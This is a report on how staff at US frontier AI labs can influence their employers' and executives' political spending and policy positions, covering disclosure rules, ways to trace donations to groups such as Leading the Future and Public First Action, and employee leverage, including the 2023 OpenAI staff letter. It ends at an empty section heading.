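# Employee influence over AI companies' political spending and policy positions

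## How AI companies spend on politics and what employees can affect

Companies in the United States lobby officials, take public positions on bills and spend money on elections to influence the laws that govern them. Since 2018, employees of technology companies have tried to change what their employers sell, fund and lobby for. In 2026, these efforts extended to political spending by the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and by the people who run them.

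CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two biggest AI political networks had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million of it on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. One network, Leading the Future (LTF), has opposed many state AI rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and has received money from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center, which wants much tighter campaign finance law, reports in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors have given over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

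Employees who object to some of this spending need to know whose money it is, because that determines what they can do about it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the federal rules, which took their present form after two court decisions in 2010. According to the FEC, the Supreme Court ruled in Citizens United v. FEC that companies may spend their own money on election messages if they act independently of candidates. The Court kept the ban on company contributions to candidates and upheld the rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves. Two months later, in SpeechNow.org v. FEC, an appeals court lifted the cap on contributions to groups that only spend independently. Super PACs came from this second case, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*.

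### Lobbying and public positions

Lobbying is the oldest channel and probably the least visible to staff. A head of policy or government affairs usually runs it and answers to the chief executive. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must register with Congress if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and must then report every quarter. GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the contents of a report in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026): the lobbyists' names, broad issue codes, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the amount spent. Gross's compliance slides (2025) add the bill number, if there is one, and a brief description, but the form has no field for which side the company took.

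Federal lobbying disclosure has other gaps. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) counts someone as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over some three-month period. A chief executive who meets a few senators each spring can therefore stay off the list of lobbyists. Gross notes that a company also need not report issues that only its unregistered employees work on. The reported totals look fairly sound, since GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports. Federal disclosure doesn't cover state lobbying, which falls under each state's own rules, and many of the AI bills in dispute are state bills.

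A few employees do contribute to lobbying. The same guidance counts research and background work as lobbying activity if the author intends it for use with officials, and at a frontier lab some of that work presumably comes from engineers and safety researchers. They can dispute the content of a briefing while it is still a draft, or decline to write it, but most of their colleagues will never see one. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) put the increase in lobbyist activity on AI at 265 percent over three years.

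A policy position is a company's stated or lobbied stance on a bill, rule or government programme. Senior leaders decide it, and no general rule obliges them to publish it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that OpenAI had supported a ten-year moratorium on states' own AI laws. In a statement of 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI backed "thoughtful regulation" and "strong safety standards", but neither phrase commits it to a position on any particular bill. Anthropic (2026) was more specific, calling for civil penalties and for a government power to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Staff can check whether lobbyists' actions match a specific position, which they can't do with a vague one. Positions are also easy to change, which makes it easier for staff to win a change and for the company to reverse it later.

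### The company's own PAC

A corporate PAC (political action committee) is the only channel funded by employees. Under the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* (short for "separate segregated fund", the legal name for such a committee), a company may pay its PAC's running costs but may not add its own money to the funds that go to candidates. It also may not reimburse employees for their contributions, through bonuses or otherwise.

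A company may ask its shareholders, its salaried managers and professionals, and their families to give to its PAC at any time. The FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025) lists engineers among the professionals, so a frontier lab may ask much of its technical staff. The company may ask its other employees only twice a year, by mail to their homes, under an arrangement that keeps the givers anonymous. Each request must state the PAC's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal, and it may suggest an amount but not a minimum. Anyone who gives by payroll deduction can cancel at any time. The PAC's filings must name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year.

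Anthropic set up a political action committee (PAC) in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported the filing on 3 April and noted the federal cap on contributions of $5,000 per employee per year. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that a bipartisan board oversees the fund and that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also have PACs. OpenAI says it has none.

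Employees can affect this kind of spending directly by giving, by ceasing to give, or by asking the board to drop a candidate and ceasing to give if it refuses, but little money is involved. *AnthroPAC* (2026), a tally of FEC records by the AI news site Transformer, shows that the PAC had raised $403,937 by 14 October. Eighty-one people giving the maximum would more than cover that. Brockman's first $25 million for LTF was about sixty times the PAC's total.

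### Company money in outside groups

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. When a company gives to one, its executives decide, perhaps with the board, and staff have no formal say. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists three super PACs that Meta backs: American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future PAC and Making Our Tomorrow PAC. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta is spending to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta both support another super PAC. OpenAI says it has not given to any super PAC.

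A company with a federal contract may not give to super PACs, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*. The ban starts when negotiations begin or the government sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first, and ends when the work is finished or the negotiations end. It does not cover state and local races, and officers and employees can still give their own money. Contractors have challenged the ban on free-speech grounds and lost, notably in Wagner v. FEC in 2015, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* recounts. An employee who spots both a federal contract and a company gift to a federal super PAC therefore has a legal question to raise, though in a large corporate group the contract and the gift may belong to different legal entities. Otherwise, staff can only press the company to change its super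 PAC giving.

Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can do political work and generally do not have to disclose their donors. LTF has a linked one, Build American AI. Public First Action is itself a 501(c)(4), with three super PACs tied to it. Outsiders know about Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action because Anthropic announced them. The company says that its two gifts total $40 million and that the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. That restriction is useful but limited, since money given for public education can free another donor's money for campaigns. Employees cannot check the gifts or their terms in the group's public filings, so the realistic request is for the company to publish what it gives and on what conditions. A company can also choose not to give to these groups. According to Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on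 Super PACs*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in February 2026 that the company gives to neither PACs nor 501(c)(4) groups because it wants to keep control of its political spending.

Trade associations lobby for a whole industry, funded by dues from member companies whose representatives help set the association's positions. This lets a company pay to fight a bill on which it has taken no public position. According to Akin Gump's *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*, a registered company must include the share of its dues that goes to lobbying in the expenses it reports. The association must name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively participates in planning it. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House do not count paying dues alone as active participation. Readers of the filings see a total, so they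 cannot tell which bill the dues were used to fight. Employees can ask the company to list its memberships, publicly disavow an association's position, or leave the association.

### Executives' own money

An executive alone decides whether to make a personal political gift. The law treats it like any other citizen's gift, so no cap applies if it goes to a super PAC, and the super PAC reports the donor's name. OpenAI says that Brockman and his wife Anna support LTF personally, and that the company neither directs LTF nor has any view into its operations. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which is on the other side.

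Employees have no formal control over such gifts. They do not supply the money or process the payment, and the company can answer their complaints by saying that the gift is not a company matter. Many staff still care whether the public sees a lab president's politics as separate from the lab's. They can try to persuade the donor, and the gift may also cause him trouble at work. That may be enough, since only one person has to change his mind. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on 1 October that Brockman had told staff he had no plans for a second $25m gift to LTF. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credited pressure from employees.

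### Three kinds of demand

Campaigns inside technology companies often combine demands to drop a contract, change a policy position and change political spending. The best-known precedents concern contracts, especially the 2018 protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. These cases are mostly a poor guide to campaigns over policy positions or political spending.

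If enough of the right engineers refuse to work on a contract, the company delivers late or not at all. A policy position needs only a few policy staff and an executive's approval, so lobbying could continue even if three hundred engineers refused to take part. A political donation needs only a signature. Most employees can therefore influence positions and spending only through indirect threats, such as leaving or embarrassing the company, and those threats must be serious enough to matter for reasons unrelated to the money in dispute. The corporate PAC is an exception because employees' contributions fund it.

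A lost fight over a contract is also poor evidence that a fight over political spending would fail. A contract can bring in revenue for years, while a political gift brings in none directly, so an executive may give up the gift far more readily. Either fight can still show whether staff will organise and whether some of them will really quit, and that knowledge carries over to the other.

The demands can work against each other. The contractor ban applies only while a company holds or is bidding for a federal contract, so employees who got their employer out of federal work altogether would also free it to give company money to super PACs in federal races. Stated positions also don't always show how a group spends its money. CNBC reports that LTF supports New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in the weaker form that the governor negotiated, yet it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores,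 the legislator who had pushed for a stronger version. Similarly, OpenAI issued a statement on 1 June after a tense meeting in May between staff and Lehane, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The statement changed what the company said about LTF but did not change any spending.

### Four tests of whether pressure worked

A claim that employees changed a company's politics has to survive four questions.

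1. Did the spending or position change? A cancelled payment counts, and so does a letter to legislators that reverses an earlier one. An apology or a promise to listen does not.
2. Did employees cause it? Timing alone is weak evidence, because bad press, legal advice or the end of an election can produce the same result in the same week. Internal messages are better, as is an executive who gives the reason unprompted.
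3. Did it last? For spending, that means at least until the next election cycle, when the super PAC asks again.
4. Did other money or suppliers fill the gap? Another donor can replace a gift, and a rival can pick up a contract.

Suppose a lab called Harrow gives $10 million in March to a super PAC active in federal races. In April its lawyers tell its executives to stop, because the company is about to bid for a federal contract and the law would bar further gifts. In May 400 employees sign a letter against the March gift, and in June Harrow announces that it will make no more. The spending has changed, so the employees' campaign passes the first test. Over the summer two of Harrow's investors give the same super PAC $12 million of their own money. In November the bid fails and the ban lifts, and in January Harrow gives the super PAC another $10 million.

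## Tracing what a company and its executives spend

Anyone checking whether a company or its executives have stopped making political donations would start with federal election records, which name donors and date their gifts. The next sources are lobbying reports, state records, company statements and nonprofit tax returns. Most of these are free to search, but the totals are easy to misread.

### Federal election receipts

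The FEC's website lets anyone look up contributions by donor, employer or committee. A super PAC must report the name, address, employer and occupation of each person who gives more than $200 in a year, along with the date and size of the gift.

Searching by name as well as by employer can find donations that an employer search would miss. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC filings, lists Greg Brockman's employer as OpenAI. Anna Brockman's entry lists no employer, only a note that the committee had asked for the information. A search for donors employed by OpenAI would therefore find only $12.5 million of the couple's $25 million.

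The same money can also appear more than once. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC on 11 February, followed by $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The founders' entries only identify whose money made up the $25 million, so adding all three gives $50 million, twice the actual amount. Campaign Legal Center (2026) seems to have made this mistake in a complaint to the FEC. The complaint lists $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder, which with the other donors comes to about $125 million, while the super PAC had reported total receipts of $75.54 million.

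The delay between a donation and its disclosure depends on the filing calendar. In an election year, super PACs on a quarterly schedule file reports in mid-April, mid-July and mid-October and at the end of January, with extra reports around elections. In other years they can file only twice. The Brockmans gave on 12 September 2025, and the public first saw their gifts twenty weeks later, in filings that Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) covered on 30 January. The A16Z gift took nine weeks to appear.

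Donations that arrive late in a campaign can stay hidden until after the vote. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, covers 15 October to 23 November and reached the FEC on 3 December, a month after the election. Super PACs must report large spending on election ads within 24 or 48 hours, so the spending is sometimes public while its funder is still undisclosed. LTF's newest super PAC, Building the Future, reported no donations through September but spent $400,000 on a Senate race in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, infer that its money came in after the reporting cut-off.

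### Federal lobbying reports

Lobbying reports come out about three weeks after each quarter ends. On 21 July, for example, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June. The company's lobbyists had worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and had met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

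The latest full-year totals are for 2025. Issue One, a political reform group, compiled the figures below for Meta, which Particle.news reported in *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and the higher figure for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Raw Story reported. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the lower Alphabet figure and the Nvidia figure. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the figures for the two younger labs.

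| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $16.62 million or $13.10 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million |

The two Alphabet figures may differ because the counters included different subsidiaries or hired firms. Anyone comparing years should stick to one count.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased their lobbying spending since then. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google roughly $6.5 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta still spends far more. It reported $7.1 million for the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $5.9 million for the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*,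 2026).

These sums cover every subject a company lobbies on. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that Google's lobbyists worked on children's online safety as well as AI in late 2025. Google reports a single amount for all its lobbying, so staff at Google DeepMind can't tell how much it spent on AI bills.

### State records

The FEC doesn't collect records of gifts to candidates for governor or other state offices. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) searched state databases and found that Brown gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz had already found Brown's $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC.

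That sum is small, but company money in state politics can be very large. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Tracing the money sometimes takes both federal and state records. LTF's federal report shows $3 million going to a Florida committee, American Mission Florida, on 4 March, but a reader needs Florida's records to see what the committee did with it.

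The easiest way to trace state lobbying is to start from a bill, then look up the company, its trade associations and its hired lobbyists in that state's register. A federal search would have missed OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that OpenAI later dropped that support.

### Company statements and tax returns

Company statements can be the fastest source and are sometimes the only one, but the company chooses what they cover. For example, a company can truthfully say that it has given nothing to a super PAC to which its president has given $25 million. It helps to check which legal entity, recipients and dates a statement covers, and whether it includes staff time and advice as well as money.

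Nonprofit tax returns are the slowest source. A 501(c)(4) group files a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. According to the news site NOTUS, the return shows the total the group raised, but the group need not publicly name its donors. A group that uses the calendar year must file by the following mid-May and can get an extension to mid-November, so some returns covering the 2026 elections won't be due until November 2027. The return also lists larger grants to other organisations, so a reader may be able to find one nonprofit's payment to another in the giver's return.

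Nonprofits can also run ads that discuss a candidate's record on AI, and they can generally keep their donors private as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

### Leading the Future's announced and filed totals

Fortune (2025) reported on 26 August 2025 that LTF was launching with $100 million. The main super PAC had by then received $25 million, all from Andreessen and Horowitz four days earlier, according to the gift dates in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracking project by the writer Molly White. Fortune named Greg Brockman as a backer more than two weeks before he gave. The amounts announced and the amounts reported in filings continued to differ widely.

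| Date | Announced for the whole network | Filed by the main super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2025 | $100 million | $25 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | $50.3 million |
| End of March 2026 | $140 million | $75.5 million |

Four people gave nearly all the money LTF has reported in its filings. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, in two instalments, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Most of the rest is bank interest, which came to $225,222 in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the reported total rose by roughly the same amount as that interest, to about $75.8 million by 30 June. Hashim and Irwin report that LTF took in no new donations in the third quarter either.

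Part of the gap exists because the announced totals include affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, while the filed totals in the table cover a single committee. A network can also announce a pledge before the donor pays. LTF said it had raised $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga, but its filing shows it received $25 million. LTF had probably counted at least $10 million of that in an earlier announcement.

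About $64 million of the announced $140 million is missing from the federal filings, even counting the $750,000 that two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, raised from the investor Ron Conway and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Some of the missing money may have gone straight to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, and some may have been pledged but never given. Brockman later dropped a second $25 million gift after pressure from OpenAI staff. If the $140 million included that gift, the announced total was at least $25 million too high.

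A reader who looks only at LTF, the main super PAC, will also miss the ads, because two other committees buy them. By early June, LTF had spent nothing directly on ads but had given $10 million each to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Adding up all three committees' receipts would count those transfers twice. White's *Tech Influence Watch* similarly warns that its totals for gifts, cash held and spending show the same money at different stages. But its $80.8 million total for the LTF network is about $5 million more than the gifts it lists, and probably includes one of LTF's transfers to Think Big.

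### Who funds Build American AI

The spending can be traced only as far as Build American AI. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, texted Transformer on 3 May 2026 that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When later asked how the work was divided, he said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but that he dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the two leaders of LTF, which funds Build American AI.

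LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered that OpenAI had never funded LTF or any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. It added that its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had given advice when LTF was starting up but had no current role.

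Leamer runs the nonprofit, so he should know who funds it, and his first message is hard to reconcile with the denials if he meant the company itself. But he may have been speaking loosely. NOTUS reports that LTF gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, a year in which the Brockmans supplied about half of LTF's receipts. If Leamer thought of their money as OpenAI's, his messages would be consistent with the company having paid nothing. OpenAI's denial on the couple's behalf would then be accurate about direct gifts, though some of their money could still have reached the nonprofit through LTF.

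Build American AI's tax return probably won't settle this, but a list of donors from the nonprofit would. Without that list, OpenAI staff could ask the company whether it, or any entity it controls, has ever paid for Build American AI's work, directly or through someone else.

### Payments through two Delaware companies

LTF's donors are on record, but Campaign Legal Center's complaint, filed on 5 May 2026, concerns where the money goes afterwards. Think Big had reported sending 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had sent 94.4 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Together, this came to more than $10.5 million.

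Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either and no sign of clients outside the LTF network. Yet American Mission's filings list payments to Summit Ridge for TV and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. The complaint argues that the companies are extensions of the super PACs and pass money on to the firms that do the work, so federal law requires the super PACs to name those firms.

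The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a violation, since a real contractor can be new and have one client. LTF has defended the arrangement as legal. The sums have grown since May, reaching $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge by late October, according to reporting by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept also reported that the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to act on complaints. Until it has one, readers can't see who produced the ads, though they can see which candidates the ads supported.

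### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

FEC records are little help in tracing Anthropic's first $20 million, so tracing it starts with the company's own post of 12 February. In it, Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention any ban on using it in elections. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described a gift to a group backing congressional candidates.

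In July, a spokesman for the group told CNBC that the money was only for educating the public on AI policy. On 21 July, when Anthropic announced its second gift, it said the same of both gifts. The original agreement may have included this limit, but neither of Anthropic's posts reproduces the agreement.

Tracing where the money goes next is harder, though Public First Action's three super PACs report to the FEC. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that one of them, Public First PAC, had sent $740,000 to the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values PAC in early 2026. If Public First Action, a nonprofit, gives to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not its donors. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group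 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic's gift by then was at most a quarter of that.

Dario Amodei's personal $1 million donation is much easier to trace. He gave it in May to the super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, and it appeared in a mid-July filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A search of only the FEC's records would find that donation but miss the company's $40 million.

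## What gives employees bargaining power, and the objections to using it

Employees who have traced a political payment still need to give management a reason to care about their opinion. Most have no say in the decision, so that reason is usually the trouble they could cause by leaving.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for people who think their organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. When someone leaves, management learns that they were unhappy but may never learn why. A complaint can explain the problem, but management can ignore it without consequence unless something backs it up, often the possibility of exit. If a researcher with a standing offer from another lab objects to a donation, her manager has to consider that she might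 leave. The same objection from a colleague with no other job options may get only a polite reply.

Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses the people best able to explain what went wrong. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) recounts that Dario and Daniela Amodei left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposite sides of the fight over AI rules. The Amodeis probably have far more political influence now than they would have had as dissenters inside OpenAI, but the staff who stayed lost two senior people who might have supported them.

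### When management gives in

A simple rule captures most of the bargaining. Management concedes when

expected departures × cost of each departure > cost of conceding

Expected departures are the people who would leave because of a refusal and would otherwise have stayed. The harm from each departure includes recruiting expenses, delayed work and whatever the person goes on to do for a rival. The disadvantages of conceding include losing the political benefit and encouraging the next campaign. Managers have to guess at these effects because nobody can measure them well.

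The next example again uses Harrow, the made-up lab where 400 employees signed a letter against a $10 million gift, but leaves out its lawyers and federal bid. All figures below are invented.

| What management believes | Departures | Cost of each | Total | Cost of conceding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signatory in 20 will leave, and replacements are scarce | 20 | $2 million | $40 million | $15 million | Concedes |
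| One in 20 will leave, but replacements are easy to find | 20 | $300,000 | $6 million | $15 million | Refuses |
| Only one in 100 will leave, and replacements are scarce | 4 | $2 million | $8 million | $15 million | Refuses |
| One in 20 will leave, but conceding would drive out 15 equally scarce colleagues who like the gift | 20 | $2 million | $40 million | $45 million | Refuses |

Management gives in after eight signatories leave if they are scarce, but only after more than 50 leave if they are replaceable. A campaign could therefore add hundreds of names to its letter and gain very little if the new signatories would never quit or Harrow could replace them by the end of the month.

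The rule fits a company's gift better than an executive's personal gift. Suppose Harrow's president owns 2 percent of the company and gives $10 million of his own money. His share of a $40 million loss would be $800,000, which may not worry him. The other executives may get nothing from the gift while their company bears the loss, so they have good reason to ask him to stop. Staff may do better by lobbying them than by writing to him.

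### What makes departures costly

Skill is the obvious source of employees' bargaining power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with advice given in 2019 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that researchers who dislike what a company does should "vote with their feet", because there aren't enough of them to go around. At that time, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. But estimates of the number of qualified people ran from 22,400 to 300,000, so it was hard to tell how scarce they were. Belfield expected more graduates to enter the field and thought employees' power would depend on whether demand grew as fast.

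Employees can credibly threaten to leave because they can do similar work at another frontier lab, and a lab that loses a researcher this way also strengthens a competitor. In 2026, one warning inside OpenAI was that researchers might leave for Anthropic. This threat is weaker if the rivals have the same politics. For example, someone who leaves OpenAI over super PACs and joins Meta has moved to a company that funds several.

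Employees can hurt a company with what they know, even if nobody leaves. In 1986, fourteen AT&T employees and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for his planned missile defence system would be too error-prone to rely on. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) cites this as an example of workers claiming a say because they know a system closely. In a dispute about political spending, the useful knowledge is instead who met whom, who drafted a briefing and who advised a super PAC, and a policy assistant may know more about that than the company's best researcher.

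Reputation matters most to companies that sell to the public. Belfield argues that Google is more exposed to reputational damage than Palantir, which relies on a smaller number of large clients. By that reasoning, OpenAI is also exposed, because its chatbot is hugely popular. A lab that recruits people by promising to develop AI safely also has a reputation to protect among job applicants, who may notice if its president pays to defeat a legislator who wrote a safety bill.

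### What weakens the threat

Unvested equity, meaning shares that employees receive only if they stay, is probably their strongest tie to the company. A researcher who fully agrees with a protest letter might still wait eighteen months for her shares before acting. Once she can sell them, the shares give her the savings to leave. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Equity also gives staff a financial interest in the policy itself. Those who expect strict AI laws to lower the value of their shares may privately welcome political spending against those laws.

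Layoffs weaken employees' threat to resign because they frighten the people who remain and make a resignation less harmful to management, which may even save a severance payment. If several companies are cutting staff at once, employees also have fewer places to go.

Staff are often divided, and few have a union that could establish what most of them want. According to IPS Journal, unions cover only 1.3 percent of US workers in professional and technical services, and tech workers often see themselves as professionals on management's side. Belfield considers the lack of unions a clear advantage for employers, along with non-disclosure agreements that can keep people quiet even after they leave.

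AI systems are changing how valuable employees are to AI companies. In 2020 Belfield thought that employees would lose power if their work shifted from research to implementation, because companies could then hire less skilled replacements. AI now writes much of the code at frontier labs and does a growing share of the research, which should have a similar effect. Engineers have little leverage in threatening to quit if an AI agent can quickly take over their tasks. Losing the people who choose the experiments and judge the results may hurt a company more than before, because each of them now directs more work. If so, bargaining power is moving to a smaller group, and the number of employees who sign a petition is a weaker sign to management of their leverage than it used to be. However, a public resignation can still embarrass a company even if an AI agent can do that employee's work.

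### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most successful threat to leave in the AI industry's history was over the firing of a chief executive, not political spending. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as a director. The board gave little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

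The firing also put the employees' money at risk. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That weekend, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the sale was in doubt. By Tuesday morning, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) relayed word that it was "essentially dead".

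Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gave the staff a level of backing that almost no one who threatens to resign has. Over the weekend it prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, and on Sunday it publicly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated the cost of hiring the whole team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That averages more than $32 million for each of 770 employees.

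On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to fire Altman three days earlier.

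The board held out at first. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that it was ready to test whether people would really quit. The letter also accused the board of saying that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. If the directors meant that, the threat to quit would have had little effect on them, because it only works on someone who wants to keep the company going. Meanwhile, other employers were trying to hire OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined him. Investors were also looking into legal action against the board.

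Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had fired him gave up their seats, and the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Plans for the share sale soon resumed, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock, according to The Information.

The staff can claim much of the credit. Hetzner says the threat of a brain drain ended the affair, and testimony in Musk's case in May 2026 supports this. Sutskever told the court that he had changed sides because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In an earlier deposition, he said the worst outcome would have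 been for them to join competitors. The prospect of departures thus influenced both Microsoft and the board, and Microsoft then made leaving much easier. Although Microsoft had no board seat, its executives also influenced the settlement by rejecting at least two candidates for the new board by text message.

### Why a minority can't expect the same result

The 2023 letter doesn't show that OpenAI's staff can get whatever they want by signing one, because signing was the safe choice for many of them. If Altman came back, the 23 people who hadn't signed would be easy to identify, and Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Employees who sign a letter against a sitting president risk retaliation for signing, and some technology companies have dismissed the organisers of such campaigns.

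Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Altman's return offered the best chance of saving the share sale, and each new signature made OpenAI's shares look less valuable without him, which gave the next person more reason to sign. By contrast, no share sale depends on whether Brockman gives to a super PAC. Investors and Microsoft also wanted Altman back in 2023, but investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz are on the other side from the staff in the fight over AI rules.

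Leaving would also have been easier in 2023. An OpenAI employee could move to Microsoft with her boss, her team and probably her pay, so her job would have changed little. A researcher who quits over a donation usually goes alone. Management could not have run the company in 2023 with the 23 people who would have remained, but it can survive the loss of a few dozen employees now. OpenAI had grown to about 4,500 employees by 2026, so a letter with 747 names would represent about 17 percent of the staff.

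A much weaker threat may still be enough to stop a donation, which is a far smaller demand than removing a board.

### What studies of AI workers have found

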